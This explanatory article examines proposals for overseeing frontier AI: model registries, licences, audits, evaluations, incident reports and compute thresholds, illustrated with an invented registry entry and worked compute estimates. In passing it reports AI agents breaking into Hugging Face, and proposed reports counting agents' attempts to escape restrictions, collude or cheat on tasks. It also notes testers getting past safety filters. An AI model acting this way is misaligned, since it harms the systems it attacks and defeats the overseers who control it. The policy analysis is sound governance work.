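# Model registries and the other tools for overseeing advanced AI: registration, licensing, audits and incident reports

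## What is a model registry, and which other oversight tools are proposed?

A model registry is a government database in which developers of advanced AI models must record basic facts about each model, including who is responsible for it, and keep them up to date. Researchers and lawmakers have also proposed other tools for overseeing the companies developing the most advanced AI, including licences, independent audits, safety tests, duties to report accidents, and tracking of the computer chips used to train models. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models in a July 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), in which all three were involved, developed the idea in detail.

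The tools differ a good deal, but they start from one problem: developers know far more about their models than governments do.

### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during its development, and how it scored on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes much of this information as undisclosed. It acknowledges that companies can have good reasons for withholding information, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. But secrecy about training data makes oversight harder. Filtering dangerous material out of the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so an official who cannot find out what the data contained lacks a useful clue to what the model can do. Outsiders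 also cannot make up for the missing information by building a comparable model, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Once a model is on sale, regulators can get some information about it from customer complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' studies. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that none of these sources exist for a model used only inside the company that built it. Regulators then depend on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper see this problem as circular, because a government needs information before it can oversee such models but needs oversight powers to get that information.

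*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a more extreme, hypothetical version of the worry, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. The milder version is ordinary practice. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, outsiders know from Anthropic's own reporting that staff at the AI company widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

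Oversight works differently in other risky industries. Kwon and Casper note that inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they begin testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. Those arrangements took a long time to build, though. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American regulators made them compulsory for public companies only after the stock market crash of 1929.

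Developers themselves cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release do not reliably show what will happen afterwards. A government can therefore learn from a filing only what the company itself has found out.

### Which models the proposals concern

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Writers disagree about how near. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability alone, with no fixed size, and the boundary moves as models gain new tools and permissions. Definitions like these suit researchers, but a statute needs a coverage threshold, which is a test that officials can apply to decide which models or companies a rule covers.

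A common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. No model had exceeded that threshold when McKernon and colleagues published their proposal in September 2024. Companies can count these operations, but the total is only a rough proxy for capability. It has become rougher now that developers also improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer.

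An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. A single registry entry may therefore represent many altered copies held by people the developer doesn't know.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its company, before or without public release. Such models often have fewer safeguards than the public version and wider access, for instance to the company's code or to the machines that train the next model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a broader definition. They count a model as internally deployed if the company relies on it for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, even when customers can buy the same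 model. Their definition covers more of the risky uses, but the narrower one picks out the models that are hardest for a regulator to notice.

### Seven tools and four jobs

The proposed tools do four kinds of work. Some collect information, some check it, one watches for harm and one grants permission.

| Job | Tool | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Disclosure | A duty to publish information for everyone |
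| Collecting | Registration | A duty to give a government specified facts about a model, without waiting for approval |
| Collecting | Compute monitoring | Tracking the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers use to train and run large models |
| Checking | Audit | An examination by an independent party, using non-public information, of whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard |
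| Checking | Evaluation | A test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold |
| Watching | Incident reporting | A duty to tell an authority about specified harms, failures or security breaches within a set time |
| Permitting | Licensing | A rule that forbids an activity until a government has reviewed it and given permission |

Disclosure gives information to the public, while registration gives it to the government. Disclosure rules require a company that sells shares to the American public to publish facts about its business, which analysts turn into something ordinary investors can use. Registration rules require a factory that handles food for American consumers to give the FDA its name, address, contact details and the categories of food it handles. A government can also publish what it receives, as the FDA does with its register of clinical trials, where one filing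 serves as both registration and disclosure.

Registers also have a legal use. When a company registers as a corporation, it names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone with a claim against it, including the state, knows where to deliver them. McKernon and colleagues want a model registry to provide the same kind of accountability.

Through compute monitoring, a government could track the hardware used for large AI models as well as questioning their developers. This is possible because large models need great quantities of specialised chips, which somebody has to sell, house and supply with electricity. *The Closing Window* proposes that companies should have to report their hardware stockpiles along with the capabilities of their models. The closest parallel outside AI is the control of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees a national registry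 of products that contain it, with details of their design and of the terms on which people may hold and distribute them. The parallel is loose, since chips are harmless when unused and have many innocent uses.

A car crash test is an evaluation. Engineers reproduce a common type of collision and measure what it does to the car and the dummies inside. The yearly examination of a company's accounts is an audit. An outside accountant goes through records that the public never sees and judges whether the figures follow the rules, so the result is a judgement about a company and its claims rather than a fact about a product. An audit also needs more rules than an evaluation. American accounting, for example, has one set of standards for how companies report their finances and another for how auditors check the reports.

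Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. Their auditors would have secure access to confidential material, verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. They think disclosure could not replace these audits, because many of the important details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some writers also use "audit" for a company's review of itself, but Brundage and colleagues do not, because they think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves.

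An auditor may run evaluations, but developers also routinely test their own models without an audit, and governments do some testing too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, and its British counterpart received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways past the filters, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

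Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. Makers and importers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which searches the reports for risks missed before the device went on sale. For AI, the reports could cover anything from a wrong diagnosis by a medical system to a model that helps someone design a pathogen. A registry entry describes a model as its developer understood it when filing, and incident reports are one way for a regulator to learn that the developer was mistaken.

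Licensing is the only one of the seven tools that requires a company to get approval before it acts. For example, a firm that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, undergo an extensive review and in some cases let inspectors into the factory. It cannot legally sell the vaccine until the agency approves it. Proposals for AI differ on whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to release one or to operate at all, and critics doubt that regulators could yet write workable standards for any of these.

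### When "registration" means permission

A rule's name is a poor guide to what the rule does. American law requires a "registration" for nearly every pesticide before anyone may sell it, and getting one requires the government's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* section, the applicant must submit the complete formula, the label and, if the government asks, a full description of the tests behind its claims. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the data and registers the product only if it will work as intended "without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". If a product does not meet this standard, the agency must give its reasons and allow 30 days for corrections before it may refuse registration. It can register a product on condition that missing data arrive later. It can also demand new data from a company that already holds a registration,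 and suspend the registration if the company does not take steps to supply them.

Pesticide registration is in effect a licence, and EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* calls it a "licensing/registration process". Guha and colleagues cite pesticides for this reason, and observe that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing.

If officials can only record filings and pursue companies that file late or falsely, an AI registry just collects information. If they can reject a filing, and the company may not go ahead until they accept it, the registry requires permission, whatever the statute calls it. Guha and colleagues found that proposals for AI registration largely agree on banning unregistered models. As long as a company can register simply by filing, such a ban penalizes failure to file but doesn't let the regulator block a model. McKernon and colleagues say their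 registry should contain no licensing requirements, though they expect that a government could build a separate licensing scheme on top of it.

Guha and colleagues warn that a disclosure requirement will keep smaller developers out of the market, much as a licensing requirement would, if the required information is expensive enough to produce.

### What "foundational" claims

McKernon and colleagues subtitled their proposal "A Foundational Tool for AI Governance". "Foundational" could mean that the other tools work better once a government has a list of models. An official who receives an incident report could look up which model was involved and who is responsible for it. An agency with time for only a few audits could start with the models whose entries look most worrying. The word could also mean something stronger, that the other tools work only once a registry exists, because nobody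 can license, audit or investigate a model they have never heard of.

McKernon and colleagues write that a registry could support licensing and connect to an incident database. They also make the stronger claim that it is essential for identifying models that break whatever safety rules a government may adopt.

The weaker claim also has some support from people wary of AI regulation in general. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief that preceded their longer article, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warned against rushing into registration, licensing or other popular schemes. Their first recommendation was incident reporting, and they described lightweight registration as a complement that would help regulators identify other models that might share a fault. Cuéllar, who had called for a national registry four months earlier, co-wrote the brief.

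## What would a registry record, and what would it miss?

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) first proposed the registry in a short essay, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They complained that officials knew about generative AI only what companies had chosen to tell them. They wanted a registry for models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would give a secure government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration.

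The essay predicted that most of the companies that complied would be harmless. It argued that the registry would still help law enforcement, because a developer that refused such a modest request would stand out as worth investigating. This would work only if investigators had some other way of learning that the developer has a model.

The essay left many practical questions open, including when during development a model would have to be registered. A year later, McKernon and colleagues answered them with a design that included eleven groups of questions for developers, rules for keeping their answers current, and penalties.

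### How the 2024 design would work

A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, either as a download or through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. McKernon and colleagues rejected an earlier deadline because a developer filing partway through development could not say how capable the finished model would be or how much computing its final training would take. Early filing would also create paperwork for the many experimental models that are soon discarded and never reach the public.

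Companies release models in many versions. OpenAI announced GPT-3 as a group of eight models, and the group had grown to at least fifty by 2024. The design therefore lets one entry cover a family of models, described by its most capable member. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the best so far by about 20% in size, training compute, amount of training data or score on a test of a dangerous capability. For any other version, the developer would report only its name.

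A model released more than two years after its family first registered would have to start a new family, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, which means it falls six- to eightfold over two years. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, the design would hold every member to the same security requirements and to any future rule that any one of them triggers.

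Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, even if they had released nothing new. The US Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would put constant pressure on companies without producing more safety information.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. McKernon and colleagues want government staff to run the registry themselves so that they learn about the technology. They warn against outsourcing, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

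Developers who broke the rules would pay a daily fine or a percentage of their annual turnover. A fixed sum large enough to deter a leading AI company could ruin a university team. McKernon and colleagues don't set the percentage, but one precedent they cite is the European Union's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

McKernon and colleagues would rely more on customers than on fines to enforce registration. Any business using a model big enough to need registration would have to check that the developer had registered it, and would face a fine if it didn't. Similarly, employers already have to check that new staff may legally work, and banks have to check who their customers are. The proposal is aimed at makers of phones, search engines and software, and wouldn't involve prosecuting individual chatbot users. These companies would demand guarantees from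 AI developers before buying. Much of the enforcement would come from the threat of losing them as customers, which wouldn't require a large staff of inspectors.

This ought to work well against a developer that wants to sell openly but hasn't filed. It is weaker against one that lies, because a buyer can confirm that an entry exists but can't read it or judge whether it is true. If the look-up finds no entry, the developer can say that the model was too small to need one. The buyer can't count the operations used in its training, so would have to take the developer's word for it.

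### What Hadfield changed in 2026

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the proposal and gives it a more general justification. She borrows the idea of "legibility" from James Scott, who described how early states drew land maps and imposed surnames to collect taxes. A government can't regulate what it doesn't know about, and it's hard for governments to learn about the most advanced models. Her coverage threshold is therefore meant to mark where the government's knowledge runs out, rather than where danger begins, and she expects the threshold to move.

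The reporting duty is nearly the same as before, and the reports would still be confidential. One difference is that developers would have to describe the sources of their training data, a requirement the 2024 design postponed.

The larger change is that the government could halt the use of a model once buyers were checking the registry. Hadfield suggests that buyers might check continually, perhaps each time their software calls a model. If officials then suspended a registration, businesses would have to stop using the model, and the registry would work as an "off-switch". Officials might use this power when one developer reports a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for.

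In the 2023 essay, a developer could lose its registration for filing badly. In the 2026 version, a developer that had filed honestly could lose it because its model looked dangerous, possibly based on a rival's report. No company would need permission to launch a model, but the government could stop one, which is part of a licensing authority's power. A suspension would have limited effect on an open-weight model, because anyone who ignored it could keep running their copy.

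Hadfield also wants a separate registry for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as signing contracts or buying goods. This one would be public, so that someone with a claim against an agent could find the person or company responsible for it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a similar registry with tiers. A basic registration would give an agent an identifier, and a fuller one would add its function, its permissions and who is responsible for it.

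### An invented entry

Suppose a company called Halvard Labs is about to release a model called Petrel 2. The company, the model and all the figures are invented, but the fields follow the 2024 design. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one, and the weights are the model's trained parameters.

| Field | What Halvard Labs files |
|---|---|
| Developer | Halvard Labs, Inc., with its company number, registered address and emergency telephone number |
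| Model and status | Petrel 2, on the market from 3 March |
| Openness | Closed: the public cannot get the weights, training data or code |
| Size | 4 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active on average |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10^26 operations, including 0.3 × 10^26 after the initial training |
| Training data | 50 trillion tokens of text, images and audio |
| Architecture | A "mixture-of-experts" network with 120 layers |
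| Hardware | A rented cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, from a named cloud provider |
| Security | Encrypted weights, which 40 employees can access |
| Evaluations | No meaningful help with biological weapons in the company's own tests; testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts |
| Functions | Answers questions and writes code; also good at finding flaws in software |
| Monitoring | Software flags suspected misuse, staff review the flags daily, and the company reports serious incidents to the government |

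An official could check the first three rows in an afternoon. Company records would confirm who Halvard is and where to deliver legal papers. A web search would show whether Petrel 2 was on sale and whether anyone could download it. The official would also need these basic facts first in an emergency, for instance to reach someone at night who could shut the model down.

Size, compute and data would show the official which rules apply to Petrel 2 and, across many entries, how fast the field is moving. Nobody outside Halvard can count the model's parameters, but the three figures constrain one another. As a rule of thumb, initial training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. Halvard's figures therefore imply

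6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is what remains of the reported total after subtracting the later training. If Halvard had reported a tenth as much compute, the official would have had good reason to ask why.

The hardware row allows a second check. Large clusters do not run at full capacity during training. At 40% of capacity, Halvard's would need about 43 days to perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The design has no entry for how long training lasted, but an official could ask Halvard, and also the cloud provider if the law allowed it. Such checks would catch mistakes and careless lies. A company determined to hide the size of its model could do the same arithmetic and file false figures that are consistent with each other.

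McKernon and colleagues would accept errors of up to 10% in a model's reported total size and compute, and up to 5% in the amount of data. They define the error in compute as the difference from an independent assessment, but they leave audits to possible later rules, so nobody would routinely make that assessment.

Halvard would report its types of data by ticking categories on a list. If it left the box for genetic data empty, an official would struggle to prove it wrong. That box could matter a great deal, because the design's example threshold for models trained mainly on biological data is a thousand times lower than the general one. The design's summary also says that the registry should record where data came from, but the detailed recommendation leaves this out for now, along with copyright status, because developers would oppose it.

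Even a full list of training sources might be less informative than it sounds. Guha and colleagues think information about a model's performance is more useful to people deciding whether to rely on it. They give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific writing. It still produced false scientific information, much as models trained on unfiltered web pages do.

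The architecture row helps an expert interpret the other rows. A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so Petrel 2 uses less computation to produce an answer than its total size suggests. McKernon and colleagues admit that regulators would find such descriptions hard to verify, and that developers might keep them vague as a result.

The regulator would have only Halvard's own description of its security precautions. It would need an inspection to find out whether 40 employees or 400 could copy the weights.

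The evaluation results are probably the most valuable part of the entry. If Petrel 2 found software flaws much better than its competitors, the official could warn the agencies responsible for computer security. But the design doesn't require any particular test, on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature, so developers would report only the tests they had chosen to run. If Halvard had never tested for biological risk, it could leave the subject out and still have filed truthfully, which gives a company worried about what a test might find a reason not to run it.

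An official could repeat some of the tests on the public version. Hadfield warns that testing through an API is incomplete, since the tester can't see which filters affected an answer, whether the company later changed the model, or which model answered a particular question. Suspicious results could justify an inquiry, but would seldom prove that the entry was false.

The last two rows differ in the same way as the first and the ninth. Public documentation would confirm what Petrel 2 is for, but outsiders would probably find out whether Halvard's staff review the flags every day only if the staff missed something serious.

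### When nobody checks

American food labels show what can happen when detailed disclosures aren't verified. According to Guha and colleagues, federal regulators gave up testing random samples of food. In 1994, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Guha and colleagues think AI disclosures could fail the same way.

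Cuéllar, one of the registry's original proposers, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. It describes California's frontier AI law as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that California still has to strengthen the system of evaluation and assessment that this approach depends on. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, an AI developer.

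A false entry could still be useful to a prosecutor. Once Halvard has stated in writing that 40 people can access the weights, it can't easily claim later that it never knew the number. But this helps only after someone discovers the lie, and the registry itself offers few ways to do that.

### Models that never reach the public

The registry would contain nothing about Petrel 2 until Halvard prepared to release it. By then, Halvard's staff might already have spent months using the model to write software or to help build Petrel 3. If the company kept the model for itself, it would never have to register it.

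McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm before release, for instance if it escaped control during testing or if someone stole its weights. In the long run, they want governments to have information about models during development, as the FDA has about drugs because companies register before clinical trials. They think this would require far more government capacity and more cooperation from developers. They consider release a reasonable place to start because it exposes a model to many people, some of whom will use it in ways the developer didn't foresee.

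That reasoning is weaker now that leading companies rely on unreleased models for important work, because enforcement through customers cannot reach a model that has no customers. Hadfield asks whether a business should have to check registration for purely internal use, and she says the answer depends on the risks, but her example is a business running an open-weight model that it has downloaded. Her paper does not settle the more troubling case of a developer using its own unreleased model.

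Registering a model when internal use begins would close much of the gap. Incomplete information is a weaker objection here than for models still in training, because a company that trusts a model with real work must already know something about it. Requiring only a short notice at that stage, with the full entry due at release, would address most of what remains of the objection.

Some newer proposals address how companies use their models internally. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. This is the use that a registry tied to public release is most likely to miss.

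### Changes after filing

An entry can also go out of date between updates. Taken literally, the 20% rule compares each new version with the best one so far, so three successive increases of 19% would make a model 69% larger without triggering a full submission. The half-yearly update should catch this, but by then customers could have been using the larger model for months.

Changes in a model's size are easier to notice than changes in its behaviour. Developers often adjust a finished model by fine-tuning, a round of extra training that takes far less compute than the original. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began advising people who were unhappy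 with their spouses to hire a hitman. A change like that could leave a model's size, training compute and amount of data almost unchanged.

In principle, a large enough rise in a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities would also trigger a full submission. But McKernon and colleagues said that reliable tests of this sort did not yet exist, and even a reliable one might not pick up a change in how a model behaves towards its users.

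### Behaviour in use

The monitoring row records what Halvard watches for and when it would respond, but not what it has found. From the entry alone, an official couldn't tell how many accounts the company had flagged for misuse that month, or how often users' prompts had gotten past Petrel 2's safeguards. McKernon and colleagues say that the registry need not be a database of incidents, though they hope it would help to create one.

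Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) have proposed reports called "model deployment cards" that would fill some of this gap and some of the one before release. The proposal came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. Companies would publish a card at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. One half would cover customers' use, with figures on misuse, attempts to defeat the safeguards and how often the model cheats on tasks. The other half would cover use inside the company and could include the number of employees with access to the weights, the share of new code that AI writes, and how often agents tried to escape their restrictions or collude with one another.

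A card like this would have given outsiders some idea of what was happening inside the companies before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite that attack as an example of the risks from agents. They say companies already have most of the data a card needs, and hope that once one developer publishes a card, others will feel pressure to follow.

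The cards would be voluntary at first, so the companies with the worst figures would have the least reason to publish them. Companies would also report the figures themselves, as they do for registry entries. A registry could make the cards compulsory by adding the same questions to its half-yearly update, but the update would then take much more work than confirming that the previous answers are still correct.

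### Secrets, hazards and paperwork

Developers regard their training data and network designs as trade secrets, and the registry's advocates largely accept this. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly contrasted their plan with the draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have put details of models in a public database. Hadfield notes in her later paper that tax offices see plenty of commercial information that never becomes public. The 2024 design also limits how much detail developers must give. An expert should be able to distinguish a model's architecture from those of similar models with different performance, but not copy it.

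But confidential files do not always stay with the government. Guha and colleagues describe how companies and financial analysts have used the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone request government records, for a form of legalised corporate espionage. The Act exempts trade secrets, but officials would have to decide which parts of an entry count as trade secrets and be ready to defend that decision.

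Secrecy also makes false entries harder to catch. A rival engineer or an independent researcher might notice at once that Halvard's figures were implausible, but neither would be allowed to see them. McKernon and colleagues see an advantage in a private registry, which would attract less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers and so be quicker to set up. They are probably right, but keeping the registry private would leave the checking to a small office still learning the subject.

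Other information could be dangerous if it leaked. Criminals might learn from test results what a model can do for them or how to defeat its safeguards, and saboteurs could use the addresses of data centres. McKernon and colleagues therefore leave out the addresses and most details of the hardware, and call for strict security. They acknowledge that government security has failed before. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and on another occasion a nun and two fellow pacifists got into a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. They still include the test results, because the registry would lose much of its value without them. One successful break-in could therefore expose the known weaknesses of every leading model.

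On paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would ask mainly for information that developers already have, and only a handful of companies could build frontier models when they wrote. Hadfield adds that a company building something so poorly understood should keep such records anyway. Guha and colleagues worry that disclosure rules requiring substantial manual work for every release would delay updates, which often fix faults. The family rule meets most of this objection, since a minor update needs only a name. It does less to help a small company registering its first model, the kind of developer Guha and colleagues worried about in their earlier policy brief.

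Some of the resistance to a registry is about the regulation that might follow. McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But besides licensing, they list other measures it could make possible, such as restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. They see this as a strength, because officials would have evidence before deciding whether to regulate. A developer that opposes those measures may resist the registry because of them, and the assurance about excessive regulation would not bind a later legislature.

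## Should the rules cover models, companies or agents?

A registry includes only models that meet its coverage threshold. If lawmakers reuse that threshold for audits, licences and incident reports, those rules will leave out the same models. *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California handles AI risk for years.

Most thresholds so far use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26, as President Biden's order did. The California law was the first American statute to use a compute threshold, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

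Compute is a practical basis for rules because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and they keep records of it because they have to pay for it. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recalls that supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated the threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research suggesting that models above the threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

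### Counting the operations

The usual estimate comes from the rule of thumb of six operations for each active parameter and token. About two of the six go into making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four into working out how the parameter should change. Suppose an invented model called Tern has 300 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its initial training takes about

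6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly (reinforcement learning). Ball and Ramakrishnan write that this later training once took about 1% of total training compute, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%. If the share is 20%, Tern's total is 7.2 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8, or 9 × 10^25, which is nine times the European threshold and 10% below the American one.

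Now suppose that another model wrote 10 trillion of Tern's training tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the other model has 600 billion active parameters, the writing took

2 × (6 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

Under an American-style threshold, Tern's developer has to register it only if the law counts this work, which would bring Tern's total to 1.02 × 10^26.

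Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question about machine-written data, along with several others. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to decide whether the lost work counts toward the model's total. A model that kept learning while customers used it would add to its total every day. A developer might also use a more efficient design found by a registered model to train a successor below the threshold, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor should be covered because of its origin.

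Lawmakers could answer all these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, but different states might answer them differently. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Companies would have reason to prefer whichever method of counting kept their models just below the threshold, and regulators might then have to investigate training practices to settle a question with little bearing on safety. A registry could avoid some of these disputes by asking for a short notice from any developer whose total reaches, say, half the threshold, since filing a form is less work than arguing about whether to file it. Disputes about who needs a licence would be worth the effort.

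Outsiders have a much harder time with the estimate. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the well-informed commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, Nesov concluded that several of the models were probably below the threshold, and halved the estimate of the hardware involved.

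The number format also makes compute totals hard to compare. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. California's definition refers only to "integer or floating-point operations", so two developers could run the same chips for the same number of days and reach very different totals.

### Frontier models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided the information that changed Nesov's mind. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning, so they are not low because it was left out.

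Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 might then list the largest Claude model but omit several others that were at the frontier when they came out. The family rule in the 2024 design could add some of the smaller ones by name, but only if Anthropic filed them as relatives of a larger model. If a business looked up one of the missing models and found no entry, Anthropic could truthfully say it never had to file one. Officials couldn't use Hadfield's off-switch on that model either, because the switch works by suspending a model's registration.

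A government could have gone on believing that its registry covered the frontier until Anthropic chose to publish its training total. Companies usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, and public estimates of Anthropic's had been too high.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute a starting point when it backed California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His reason is that the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their data.

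McCandlish also said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. California did say that the attack fell short of its law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But reporting rules also specify which kinds of harm count, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have covered the attack.

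Moving the threshold to 10^25 operations would help for a while. At the rate McKernon and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in 27 to 30 months. A developer could then use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. That rate dates from 2024, and progress may have sped up since. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capabilities to better algorithms, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

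California's law partly allows for this by requiring a state department to report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. At the rate above, the compute needed for a given performance would fall by 60 to 65% between reports, and the legislature would still have to act on each report. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were below 10^26 in 2025, although CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

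A fixed threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations for models well behind the best. SB 1047's sponsors responded to this criticism by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with little expertise would spread their attention over too many models. That is a serious problem for a licensing office, which has to review every application, but a smaller one for a registry, where an unnecessary entry means some paperwork for the developer.

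### Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers could use something other than compute to decide what the rules cover. Each alternative goes out of date in a different way, and a developer could get around any of them to avoid registering.

| What the threshold measures | How it goes out of date | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better methods need less of it | Leave disputed kinds of compute out of the total |
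| Number of parameters | Small models catch up with older large ones | Build a smaller model and let it compute for longer when answering |
| Amount of training data | Better data and reinforcement learning replace sheer quantity | Train on less text, chosen more carefully |
| Capability | Models reach the top score on the test | Skip the test, or run it half-heartedly |
| Field of use | Models acquire uses nobody planned | Call the model general-purpose and leave the regulated use to customers |
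| Revenue | Growth and inflation bring in more companies | Keep the best model in-house and sell little |
| Spending on AI | Costs fall and a cheaper laboratory reaches the frontier | Have a partner pay for the computing |

Rules based on model size can miss capable models, even though size looks like the simplest measure. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, along with o1-mini, which was far smaller but still outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold too.

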